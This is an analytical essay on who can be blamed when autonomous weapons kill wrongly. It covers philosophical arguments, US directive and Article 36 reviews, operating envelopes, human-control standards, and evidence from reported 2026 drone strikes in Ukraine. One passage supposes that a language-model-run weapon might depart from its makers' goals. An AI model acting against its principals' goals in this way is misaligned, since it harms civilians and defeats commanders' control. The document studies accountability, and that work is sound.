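Matthias's account of learning machines also sets too high a standard of foresight for blame. In a footnote he dismisses statistical predictions because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will. That is true, but people can deserve blame for a risk without knowing how it will turn out. To deserve blame, a driver who speeds past a school every morning needs to know roughly how dangerous his driving is, but not whether he will hit a child. Matthias comes close to admitting this when he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings.

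Sparrow's responsibility gap arises only if the weapon acts on something like its own beliefs and values, so unpredictability alone is not enough. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, note that few robots fit the argument, since a robot must be sophisticated enough to choose its own ends but unable to feel pleasure or pain. Sparrow later conceded much of the point. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he suspected that his argument depends on a more demanding idea of autonomy than that paper's working definition. He wrote that some weapons then being designed would probably have no agency at all, so they arguably just carry out their commanders' intentions.

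The full trilemma therefore does not apply to the Harpy or to the munition that hit the lorry. It might come closer to applying to a weapon run by a language model, since such a model can depart from its makers' goals while working out how to carry out a task. Simpler weapons still raise a more modest worry, that everyone involved may have been careful and still not foreseen the killing.

### The decision to launch

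Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, disputes step 3, the claim that it is unjust to blame the commander. He imagines a car factory that runs without people, except for one who must press a button to start each production cycle. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car around a makeshift part instead of stopping. The person at the button did not foresee this and could not prevent it, but nothing would have happened if he had not pressed it. Calderonio argues that every AI system depends on people in this way, however cleverly it adapts. He therefore rejects Sparrow's comparison with parents, because grown-up children no longer need anyone to set them going.

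Calderonio concludes that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon can deserve moral blame if it kills the wrong person. On this view, the commander meets the control condition by choosing to launch the weapon, and the knowledge condition by knowing that such weapons can make errors. Himmelreich (2019) also disputes that commanders lack the control that responsibility requires.

The reply works well where people have measured a weapon's error rate. Suppose again that the munition in the lorry strike mistakes one civilian lorry in every 200 for a launcher, and that the risk is independent and equal for each lorry. If no launcher turns up first, a commander who expects two lorries to pass during the search accepts a 1% chance of hitting one. If he sends the same munition over a supply road that a hundred lorries will use, the chance is about 39%. He cannot know which driver might die in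 either case, but he needs a very good reason to launch in the second.

The argument works less well for the bombing of the surrendering soldiers. Knowing that a weapon may make errors is different from knowing that it may massacre prisoners out of revenge. Calderonio seems to see the difficulty, because he says that putting all the blame for the redesigned car on the person at the button "may be too much", and at one point he claims only to narrow the gap. The commander is causally responsible because nothing would have happened without the launch, but this proves little, since the dispatcher who sent the pipes is causally responsible too.

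Sparrow could answer by comparing the weapon with a soldier. Every commander who sends out a patrol knows that soldiers sometimes murder prisoners. If a well-trained soldier with a clean record murders one, the commander may deserve some blame for poor supervision, but most of the blame belongs to the soldier. If a machine takes the soldier's place, the commander is no guiltier than before, and nobody is left to bear the soldier's share of the blame. This answer is good for a machine that decides as a soldier does, but much weaker for a munition that compares shapes with a stored profile, because the people who chose the profile and the search area made most of the decision that a soldier would have made.

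Commanders also have a motive to exaggerate the responsibility gap. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing ethical danger is that commanders will use autonomous weapons as a pretext for giving up their responsibility for judgment. For example, an officer who never read a weapon's manual would benefit if nobody could be blamed for a killing.

### Blame shared among many people

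Sparrow asks of each candidate separately whether they could fairly take the blame. Another reply is that several people may each deserve part of it, so an investigator need not find one person who deserves it all. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility in this way. If an autonomous weapon operates within that chain, its creators and its civilian and military superiors can share responsibility for what it does. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a paper on governing groups of people and AI agents, cites evidence that ordinary people also spread responsibility across the people and machines involved.

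This fits many real accidents. In the lorry strike, the data supplier, the programmers and the operator might each have cut a corner. None of them would have done anything monstrous, but together they would have killed three people. Someone looking only for a single culprit could easily conclude that there was none.

However, sharing blame among several people cannot create blame where there is none. If six people all worked carefully and nobody could have foreseen the killing, none of them is to blame.

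A group might still be to blame when none of its members is. Suppose three officers are deciding whether to launch a munition. Their rules allow it only if the software suits the terrain and the area is free of civilians, and they vote on each condition separately. The first officer thinks the software is suitable but the area isn't clear, the second thinks the reverse, and the third thinks both conditions are met. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so they launch, although two of the three believe they shouldn't. If the munition kills a farmer, the first two can say that they voted against one of the conditions, and the third can say that he had good evidence and could not have launched it alone.

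Philosophers call this kind of vote a discursive dilemma. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a proof by Braham and van Hees that such a procedure can avoid both responsibility gaps and fragmented responsibility only if one person dictates the decision. This is a reason to have one named officer authorise each launch, as long as that officer has the information and the power to refuse.

Sparrow would probably not accept the group as a substitute for a person. He wants armies to be able to hold individuals responsible, and he thinks a victim's family should learn the reasons for the killing. Punishing an organisation is also indirect, since, as Champagne and Tonkens point out, fining a corporation works only because it hurts the people who have a stake in it. But blaming the group can at least lead an inquiry back to individuals. Somebody decided that the three officers should vote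 on each question separately, perhaps without a good reason.

Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that armies will often need such arguments. He says that in almost all cases one or more people are obviously responsible for the decision to deploy and for everything that follows from it. The claim about the decision is plausible, but the claim about everything that follows has the same weakness as the start button argument, because a person can be fully responsible for a decision without deserving blame for every consequence.

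### Blame accepted in advance

Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that an army cannot fairly blame a commander who never agreed to take responsibility. They dispute step 5, the claim that there is no other candidate for blame. They propose that a president or general could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the army's autonomous robots do, as a condition of holding office. She would have to agree freely, knowing that the robots make their own choices. If someone forced her to sign, that person would be to blame instead. She would also get the praise if the robots did well.

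They compare this to a ship's captain accepting blame for what his officers do, even if nobody can show that he caused it. If no one is willing to sign, the army should not use the robots.

The proposal resembles scapegoating, as its proponents admit, but they think consent removes the unfairness. Consent can make it fairer to penalise someone, but it doesn't make her guilty. A mother may sincerely offer to serve her son's sentence for robbery, but a court will refuse because she didn't commit the crime. Sparrow would probably say the same about the president. The president could tell the families of the surrendering soldiers that she had signed a form two years earlier, but she couldn't explain why the aircraft bombed the column. Sparrow might also doubt that an officer consents freely when her promotion depends on it.

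The signature is more useful before a killing than after it. A general who will have to answer for everything the robots do has a strong reason to find out how engineers tested them and whether they can recognise surrender. If she signs without asking, she deserves ordinary blame for carelessness. Champagne and Tonkens suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, since widespread refusal might be enough to stop the development of such weapons.

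A cynic might expect a new general to sign after every disaster. The paper's answer is that people learn from disasters, so each one should make the next general less likely to sign. That seems optimistic if the country is losing a war.

### Punishing the machine

The essay in The Gradient disputes step 4, the claim that it makes no sense to blame the machine. It concerns future robots that could make moral distinctions in battle and learn from criticism. Such a robot would feel no pain, but it would have what the essay calls machine guilt, an internal state that represents the robot's wrongdoing and how serious it was, and that changes how the robot will judge similar situations.

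In the essay's version of Sparrow's case, the robot bombs the column because enemy troops had recently faked a surrender and then attacked. People could tell the robot that the earlier attack did not justify the bombing, and it could acknowledge the fault and change its future behaviour. On this account, a robot that can respond to blame in this way can deserve blame.

The essay concedes that treatment that does no harm is not strictly punishment. But destroying or disabling the robot could still express condemnation, and lesser penalties could teach it not to repeat the offence. Condemnation and correction are also respectable reasons for punishing people. If the only thing missing is the satisfaction of making an offender suffer, the essay holds that this was never a good reason to punish.

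That is a fair challenge to Sparrow's view of punishment, but it makes punishing robots look unnecessary. The essay allows that engineers could build robots that correct themselves as soon as someone tells them they did wrong. Punishing them would then be only symbolic. Sparrow would probably answer that a robot that cannot suffer loses nothing when it is punished, so the victims' families receive no justice. If engineers made it able to suffer, the army would again be risking the lives of beings that matter.

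People do blame robots, whether or not robots deserve it. In an experiment that the essay describes, a robot called Robovie wrongly told players that they had found too few objects to win a game. 65% of the players held Robovie at least partly accountable, although the experimenters were secretly controlling it, whereas none held a vending machine accountable. Hellström describes another study in which people blamed a delivery robot more when it made more decisions without asking a human. An army could therefore help its own people escape blame by describing a weapon as highly autonomous. The philosopher John Danaher has the opposite worry, that people who get no satisfaction from punishing a robot will look for a human scapegoat.

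Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, would set aside the question of what a machine deserves. They take their model from maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship, which nobody supposes is conscious, and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, because the owner may be abroad or hard to identify. A similar rule might help people harmed by an AI system that has outlived its owner. It would do little for the victims of an army's munition, because the owner is known and the munition has usually been destroyed in the explosion.

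### How the cause changes the blame

Suppose an army buys a munition designed not to attack surrendering soldiers, and the munition kills nine men with their hands up. Who deserves blame depends on why it attacked them.

The responsibility gap is narrowest when someone ignored a known limit. Suppose the manual states that a munition cannot recognise surrender in the dark, and a major launches it at midnight over a trench where men have been surrendering since dusk. He knew about the limit and could have waited for daylight. Even Sparrow would find no gap here, since he holds that people who use a weapon despite a limit its makers disclosed take on the responsibility. If the makers knew about the limit but left it out of the manual to avoid losing the sale, most of the blame moves to them, and the major may deserve none.

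If a cracked lens blurred the picture, an investigator can ask whether someone skipped an inspection or fitted a cheap part. Perhaps no one did, because some cracks are too small for any reasonable inspection to find. In that case nobody is to blame, but Sparrow accepts such accidents as inevitable in war.

The gap in responsibility is widest if the munition was unpredictable but not broken. Suppose it had not fired in any of its 3,000 trials with surrendering soldiers, which covered every condition the testers could think of. On the day of the attack, ash from a burning village drifted across the trench, a condition nobody had anticipated, and the software misclassified the men's raised arms as rifles. The lens was clean, and the major had followed the manual.

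Even so, the people involved knew something about the risk. A munition that wrongly attacked once in every thousand surrenders would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials, so the testers could not confidently rule out an error rate that high. The officials who approved the munition might deserve blame for accepting that risk if they expected thousands of surrenders. If they expected only a handful, it is hard to say what anyone should have done differently, and perhaps nobody deserves blame for the nine deaths.

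That excuse no longer holds once investigators trace the attack to the ash. The army can then add this limit to the manual, and a commander who launches the munition over another burning village is in the same position as the major who launched it in the dark. But if investigators wrongly blame a cracked lens, the army will replace its lenses, and the next commander will have no reason to worry about the smoke.

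## Fixing correct behaviour and permitted use before deployment

The major had a defence because he followed his manual when he launched over the ash-covered trench, and the manual contained no warning about smoke. If the army had written the manual after the attack, his defence would have depended on who wrote it.

Suppose an army buys a small loitering drone to destroy self-propelled howitzers, which are heavy guns on tracked vehicles. The drone attacks a combine harvester and kills the farmer. The manufacturer thinks the army obviously shouldn't have flown it over farmland at harvest time, while the army thinks the drone obviously should have recognised a harvester. Both may be sincere, and unless somebody wrote down beforehand which of these was required, an investigator can't show that either is wrong.

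The investigator needs a specification of what the drone must do and an operating envelope that sets limits on how people may use it, both written before the death. Nobody can identify a malfunction without a specification to compare the drone's behaviour against. If there is no operating envelope, the only misuse anyone can prove is use for an unlawful purpose.

### Legal review

Defining a weapon's correct behaviour and permitted use starts with a legal review. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its Department of Defense requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before the weapon enters service.

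Devitt (2023) points out in *Meaningful Human Command* that international law does not specifically rule out autonomy in military platforms, which leaves the limits on autonomy open to interpretation. Reviewers can therefore seldom approve or reject a weapon outright. They might find the howitzer drone lawful against artillery in open country but unlawful over a town, and those conditions become the first draft of the envelope. If the army later flies the drone over a town, the state can't claim that the danger was unforeseen.

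The state reviews its own weapon and Article 36 does not oblige it to publish the result, so the quality of the review depends on how thorough the state wants to be. Careless reviewers might conclude that the drone is lawful "when used in accordance with the law", which is true of any weapon that has a lawful use. Lawyers may also review too little of the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the weapon now includes the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. If the lawyers examine only the drone, they will miss any separate program that directs where it looks for howitzers.

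### Testing and approval

Under the Department of Defense's directive, tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy using countermeasures. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator before continuing. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, noted that the previous version used the word "ensure" and called the new wording softer. The new wording is also more realistic, because no number of trials can guarantee how a weapon will behave. But somebody now has to decide how much confidence is sufficient, and an investigator can check that decision only if the required level is recorded.

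Even an accurate error rate can mislead when the tests differ from the battlefield. Suppose testers drive 6,000 civilian vehicles past the howitzer drone's camera and it mistakes 15 of them, or one in 400, for howitzers. All 15 are combine harvesters, because the pipe that unloads the grain looks like a gun barrel. The test included 300 harvesters, so the drone mistook one in 20 of them. In a farming district where half the August traffic is harvesters, it would mistake one vehicle in 40, which is ten times the rate in the test report.

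The test report will matter later because it shows which errors people knew about. The farmer's death was a within-tolerance error if the approving officials saw the figure for harvesters and accepted it, but not if they saw only the average, because then they never accepted the risk he faced.

Besides checking a new American weapon's accuracy, the senior officials who approve it must verify before it enters service that somebody will monitor changes in its surroundings, its data and the way people use it. They must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible, but it means that the weapon in the field may soon differ from the one the officials approved.

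Suppose engineers retrain the drone on more pictures of harvesters, and it then makes half as many mistakes with them but begins to attack grain trailers. The directive requires new tests after such an update to check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. It requires a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that the old approval no longer covers them. Ten updates might each look minor but together make the drone behave quite differently. An envelope should therefore name the software version it covers, so that an investigator can compare it with the version on the drone.

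Officials must record why a weapon is exempt from the senior review, and commanders may not use it outside the exemption without specific approval. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) quotes a spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that the department had not yet required the review for any weapon. The department has disclosed little about specific weapons since, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A waiver removes the requirement for senior review but not the testing rules. AGORA, a collection of AI laws, summarises a statute under which Congress must be told of any waiver within 30 days, including the reason for it and its expected duration.

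On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego warned the Secretary of Defense that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) added that an adversary might deliberately trigger such an incident to make an allied country restrict or close its bases to American forces. Because the rules may change every year, an investigator has to find out which version was in force when officials approved the weapon.

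### Limits, training and a name

An operator should be able to check each limit in an envelope before launch, and an investigator should be able to check it afterwards, so "at least two kilometres from any building on the current map" is a better limit than "sparsely populated areas". Vague limits favour whoever interprets them after a death, often a senior officer judging a junior one. If limits are so strict that no unit can do its job within them, every unit will ignore them, and investigators will learn little from a breach about the person who was on duty when someone died.

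Training determines what the operator should have known. The US armed services must certify that their operators have learned what the system can do, and the training must cover its limitations in realistic conditions, including what the enemy might do to it. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.

A course can meet these rules on paper and still teach operators how to launch the weapon without teaching them how it errs. In an example from Devitt, a sensor reports 95% confidence that an object is an enemy truck. The figure measures how well the image fits the software's model, which may be a poor guide to what is there. In fog the software might classify every vehicle as a truck, and an enemy might use cardboard wheels to fool it. An operator who has learned only that 95% is a high number will trust the sensor when he shouldn't. A course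 can also go out of date, as when the instructors taught one version of the software and the unit uses the next version.

The last step is for a named person to authorise each use. This gives an investigator somebody to question and records what that person intended. The intention matters because the directive defines an unintended engagement by what commanders or operators intended to attack. A data recorder may show where the drone flew but not what its commander intended, so without a written order he can change his account afterwards.

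An officer's signature does little to establish responsibility if he signs for a hundred flights at once or doesn't know what he is signing. Devitt argues that a commander who receives only partial information, chosen to suit somebody's agenda, is not acting freely enough to be morally responsible. The order should therefore list the information the commander had. Devitt also describes Australia's system of control, which requires an auditable trail of decisions from a weapon's design to its use.

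### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments want people to keep "meaningful human control" over weapons, but Devitt considers the word "meaningful" subjective and ambiguous. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more precisely by setting two conditions.

They called the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons for and against what it does, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the vehicle below turns out to be a harvester with a farmer in it, that is a reason to hold fire, and the weapon should do so. The second condition is tracing. An investigator must be able to trace the outcome back to at least one person who designed or used the system, understood what it could do, and knew that they could be held responsible for it.

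A land mine can meet the tracing condition, because the soldier who buries it understands how it works. But it fails the tracking condition, because it explodes under a child as readily as under a soldier. A very capable drone that reliably spares civilians could meet the tracking condition but fail the tracing condition, if nobody in the design team or the unit understands how it spares them or when it might stop doing so.

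Whether a weapon meets the tracking condition also depends on where and when people use it. The howitzer drone responds fairly well to the presence of civilians in March, when the harvesters are in their sheds, but badly in August. A good envelope confines the weapon to circumstances in which it responds to the right reasons. Training and a signature let an investigator trace the result to a person.

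Tracking is a useful test only if the relevant reasons include those in the law of war, whatever the commander wants. Otherwise the munitions that burned the relief lorries in the besieged town would pass, because they responded perfectly to their commander's reason for using them, which was to starve the townspeople.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the weapon when it attacks, so careful preparation can count as control. The ICRC wants more than preparation and, as Devitt reports, has called for effective supervision, with people able to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

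Official policies are less exact than the philosophers' accounts. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares this with British policy, which calls for "appropriate human oversight", and with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The word "appropriate" leaves whoever sets the limits on the weapon's use to decide how much judgment or oversight is enough.

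### Advance control directives

Devitt takes control by preparation furthest. She proposes that a commander decide beforehand what a weapon may do and sign an "advance control directive". The directive is for weapons that act too fast for a person to follow, or that do so little for so long that nobody can keep paying attention. She modelled it on the advance care directive, in which patients set out the treatment they want if they become unable to decide for themselves.

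The commander would first rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They would slow the simulation of a fast weapon enough to think about each of its decisions, and speed up that of a slow weapon to reach the next event. They could also practise with bad information. Devitt describes a tool that puts false sensor readings and delayed messages into a war game.

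The resulting document would cover much of what an envelope covers, including the weapon's capabilities and vulnerabilities, the terrain and weather, the permitted missions and the safety procedures. It would also cover the commander's goals and attitude to risk, legal obligations, the recovery of damaged weapons and the records that people will need afterwards. It would separate the functions the manufacturer answers for from the behaviour the commander authorised. Unlike an ordinary envelope, which may apply to every unit that owns the weapon, this document ties one commander to the missions it authorises.

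Devitt takes seriously the objection that nobody can foresee enough to settle these matters before deployment. Her own model, the advance care directive, supplies the best evidence for it. Patients have signed these directives since the 1970s, and she cites extensive evidence that they often make no difference to the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and few conversations beforehand go deep enough to cover what happens. War is at least as unpredictable. She recalls the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

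Devitt replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a small set of functions, and that it will keep to what was agreed. This works for limits on time and area. A clock can end a flight after forty minutes, and satellite navigation can keep a drone inside a box, even if something unforeseen happens. It works poorly for limits on conditions, because the weapon first has to detect that conditions have changed. The munition that fired through drifting ash detected nothing unusual. Devitt notes that some researchers think it may be impossible to make software detect when it is untrustworthy. Since a commander can't foresee everything, she should keep the area small and the flight short to limit the harm from whatever she has missed.

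Another weakness of the medical comparison is that patients accept risks to themselves, while a commander accepts risks that fall mainly on other people. Devitt answers that commanders risk legal responsibility and lasting moral injury. That may make them careful, but the farmer in the harvester still has not agreed to the risk.

### The 2026 UN text

The UN expert group whose definition of these weapons appeared earlier also agreed on language about control. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript, records the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarising the report that the group adopted on 4 September 2026. He told delegates that it requires control and human judgement to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law, and specifies how people exercise them. It also lists measures to reduce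 risk at various stages of a weapon's life. These measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances, which for the howitzer drone would mean finding out about the harvesters before August.

The text requires less of people during an attack. Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement do not create a new legal standard or require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told delegates that states should choose their own forms and methods of control.

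Earlier drafts may have been stricter. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the phrase that the chair and Türkiye used in September, "human" comes directly before "judgement" only, so a government could argue that the control need not be human. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes another change, made in January, from "user" to "operator", which could matter to a commander who authorises an attack but never touches the controls.

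In August the ICRC (2026) highlighted the July draft's ban on using these weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires, and its requirement that they be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The group cut parts of the draft. Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The agreed text binds nobody by itself, because the group could only recommend it to the convention's member states.

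### A one-page envelope

For the howitzer drone, all this could fit on a single page. The officials who approve it decide that no flight may have more than a 1% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle. The software misidentifies one harvester in 20, so a single harvester passing the camera would create a 5% chance of an attack, and the officials ban flights near harvesters. The drone made no mistakes with the other 5,700 vehicles in the test, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that its true error rate for such vehicles is below about one in 1,900. At that rate, 19 passing vehicles would bring the risk to just under 1%, so the officials set the limit at 19 per flight.

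| Subject | Limit | Who or what applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Recognition software 4.1 only | Maintenance crew |
| Targets | Three listed models of tracked howitzer | Drone |
| Area | One box of up to 12 square kilometres, at least 2 kilometres from any building on the current map | Operator draws the box; drone stays inside it |
| Duration | 40 minutes, after which the drone disarms and lands | Drone |
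| Conditions | Daylight, visibility above 3 kilometres, no smoke or lying snow | Operator |
| Traffic | No more than 19 civilian vehicles expected, from a count at the same hours within the past two days | Commander |
| Harvesters | None in the box | Commander |
| Lost signal | Drone breaks off after 60 seconds | Drone |
| Training | Operator certified on version 4.1 within six months | Unit |
| Authorisation | Battalion commander signs for each flight, recording the target, box, time and traffic count | Commander |

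An investigator can use the third column to decide where to start. The engineers would have to explain a 55-minute flight, and the operator would have to explain a takeoff in smoke.

Even this page has a flaw, because a commander can follow its rule about the count and unknowingly break its rule about harvesters. On a Monday in August, the battalion commander signs for a flight using a count from Sunday afternoon, which found eleven vehicles and no harvesters. Nobody in the district harvests on a Sunday, but on Monday four harvesters are working in the box. If each passes the camera once, the drone has about a 19% chance of attacking at least one. It kills a farmer, and both the commander's accuser and her defender can cite the page.

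The officials could fix it by requiring somebody to check the whole box, for example with an unarmed drone, in the thirty minutes before launch. A commander who skipped the check would clearly be outside the envelope, and one who checked and saw no harvesters would be inside it. A harvester could still enter the box ten minutes after launch. The officials would have to accept that risk in writing or ground the armed drone until the harvest is over.

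## Collecting evidence after a lethal incident

Suppose the officials accept the risk of a late harvester in writing, and a week later the howitzer drone kills another farmer. An investigator can learn what the drone and its users should have done from the one-page envelope, but she still has to find out what they did. Some of the evidence was inside the drone, which exploded in the attack. The rest is on the operator's tablet, in the maintenance shed and on the manufacturer's computers, and may soon be lost. Tablets overwrite old data, crews load new missions, and an engineer may install a fix that overwrites the software version used in the attack. The investigator should therefore ground the other drones from the same batch and copy their memories before anybody touches them.

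### What each record can show

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mission settings | The search box, time limit and target list that the operator loaded | What the commander wanted |
| Software version | Whether the drone ran the version that officials approved | Whether that version was good enough |
| Sensor recordings | What the camera captured, including smoke or poor light | How the software interpreted it |
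| Target scores | How closely the software matched each object to a target | Why the match was so close |
| Communications | When the link worked and which commands arrived | Whether the operator understood what he saw |
| Operator actions | Which controls the operator used, and when | Why he used them |
| Maintenance history | Repairs, inspections and known faults | Whether crews did the work they signed for |
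| Wreckage | The type of weapon, missing or broken parts, any surviving memory | Who launched it, and often which damage came before the impact |

Comparing two records can overturn the conclusion that either one suggests. Suppose the drone, whose clock is set by satellite, hit the harvester at 11:12:05. The operator's tablet shows that he pressed the abort button at 11:12:20, so he seems to have reacted fifteen seconds too late. But the investigator finds that the tablet's clock was forty seconds fast, which means he pressed the button twenty-five seconds before the impact. The radio log shows that the link had dropped five seconds before he pressed it, so the command never arrived, and the envelope allows the drone to carry on for sixty seconds without a signal. The operator was not too slow, and the sixty-second limit looks like a mistake.

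Investigators should be equally suspicious of paperwork about software. The maintenance history may show that a mechanic installed version 4.1 on 3 August. The investigator can check this by computing a hash of the installed program, a short string of characters that changes if even one character of the program changes. If the hashes from the rest of the batch match version 4.0, either the mechanic signed for work he didn't do or the installation failed and nobody noticed.

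Target scores are much more useful if the log includes objects that the drone did not attack. If the drone attacks anything that scores at least 0.80 and it attacked a harvester that scored 0.83, that could have been a one-off error. But if three other harvesters scored 0.76, 0.78 and 0.79 on the same flight, the drone had been close to attacking harvesters throughout. The investigator also needs the picture that the software received, which is often smaller and coarser than the video on the operator's screen. The sharper video alone may not show how the software could have mistaken a harvester for a gun.

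Without the weapon or the unit's records, investigators have to rely on witnesses, fragments and overhead images. Such evidence may prove that an attack happened but not identify the weapon. On 3 June 2020, 17 civilians died in or near their homes at Qasr Bin Ghashir in Libya. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo there, obtained imagery that clearly showed heavy explosive attacks on the area but was too coarse to identify the type of ordnance or its origin.

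### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

Investigators had more evidence in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small Russian drone that looks like a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station there, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. In the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told him that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

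The New York Times reported the account of Ukrainian officials, investigators and drone experts, who believe that somebody programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software would pick the exact target, most likely a propane tank. The drone never reached a tank. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, it failed to clear an apartment building on its approach and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes it as failing to get around a building near the station. These descriptions may differ only in wording, or they may refer to different faults, with the drone flying too low in the first and failing to turn in the second.

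Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's article, lists reasons to think the drone had no pilot. The drones in these attacks had cameras but no antennas. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found the Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Its data was unencrypted, so they could view stored images of the terrain, which the drone used to navigate by landmarks, and read code that showed which kinds of object it would recognise and attack.

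The case that the drone selected its own target rests mainly on the recognition code, because a drone that only flies to coordinates doesn't need a list of things to attack. Missing antennas and radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering by radio, but they don't show that the drone selected its own target. Other drones in this war fly to coordinates that a crew enters before launch, and some have pilots who steer them through a fibre-optic cable. A cable-guided drone should leave a spool in the wreck, but fixed coordinates are harder to rule out. Bondar called the minicomputer "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but it can't rule out fixed coordinates on its own. The same computer could compare the ground with stored pictures, or keep a drone locked on to something that a pilot had already chosen.

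It therefore matters which drone the code came from, and the accounts differ. Kramer writes of the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack", while Tom's Hardware mentions modules both from this attack and from intact test drones. A Norwegian news agency report, Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), says the chips Ukraine analysed came from drones that did not explode, which would exclude the one that killed three people. These accounts could all be true if another drone in the group came down intact. In that case, investigators are inferring the fatal drone's targets from the other drone's code. The inference is reasonable if the whole group ran the same software, but Russia was testing these drones, and testers often vary the software between aircraft.

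Ukrainian officials showed reporters the debris of two drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article. Nvidia could recognise its product but not the software running on it, so readers depend on the officials' account of the code. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so its officials have reason to make Russian weapons sound frightening. They also have a strong practical reason to get the analysis right, because they have to stop future drones.

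If the Ukrainian findings are accurate, they are evidence that nobody had a radio link to the drone when it struck, and that its makers had prepared drones of this kind to attack objects such as propane tanks.

It is still unclear why the drone hit the wall. It may have matched its terrain images badly and drifted off course, or recognised a tank and flown straight at it because its software didn't account for a building in between. A control surface may have jammed, or the planned route may have been too low. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said that the drone had been trained in virtual reality, so a real street may have contained something the simulation lacked. Terrain images and a list of targets cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a record of the drone's height, position and control movements over its last few seconds could help.

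A route stored in the wreckage may show where somebody sent the drone, but not who sent it or on whose orders. Local air defence officials say that Russia has aimed these drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as military recruitment centres. That suggests a policy, but a charge of criminal intent would also require orders, messages and witnesses from the Russian side to show what particular people knew and wanted. Markings on the parts can help investigators trace suppliers and smugglers, but they do not identify the launch crew. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence used such markings to date a Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile to March 2025, after Western export restrictions had begun.

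### Bakhmut and the Kargu-2

A Ukrainian attack near Bakhmut, reportedly in 2024, left far less evidence. It became public only on 10 June 2026, after the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described it to New Scientist. He said that ten quadcopters flew to the front in "Terminator mode" to kill whatever they found in a particular area. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), he said there was no connection to the drones and no video. The only check came later, when piloted drones flew over the area. Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, reports that they found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

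Even if Kokhanovskyy's account is true, the later flight recorded only the aftermath. On a heavily contested front, two bodies and a truck do not establish which weapon killed the men. The soldiers might have been wounded already, or trying to surrender. The flight also did not account for all ten drones, and some may have hit something that nobody looked for. Kokhanovskyy makes drones for a living, and his promise that "everything will be dead" could be read as advertising. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the attack, and its official policy forbids this use of AI.

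Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that such drones may leave few operator logs or video feeds, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. The drones in Zaporizhzhia had no radio link either, but they still yielded a good deal of evidence because some of their computers survived and the other side collected them. Without a link, the operator receives no copy of the evidence, so what can be recovered depends on whether the drone keeps a record that survives the explosion, and on who finds it.

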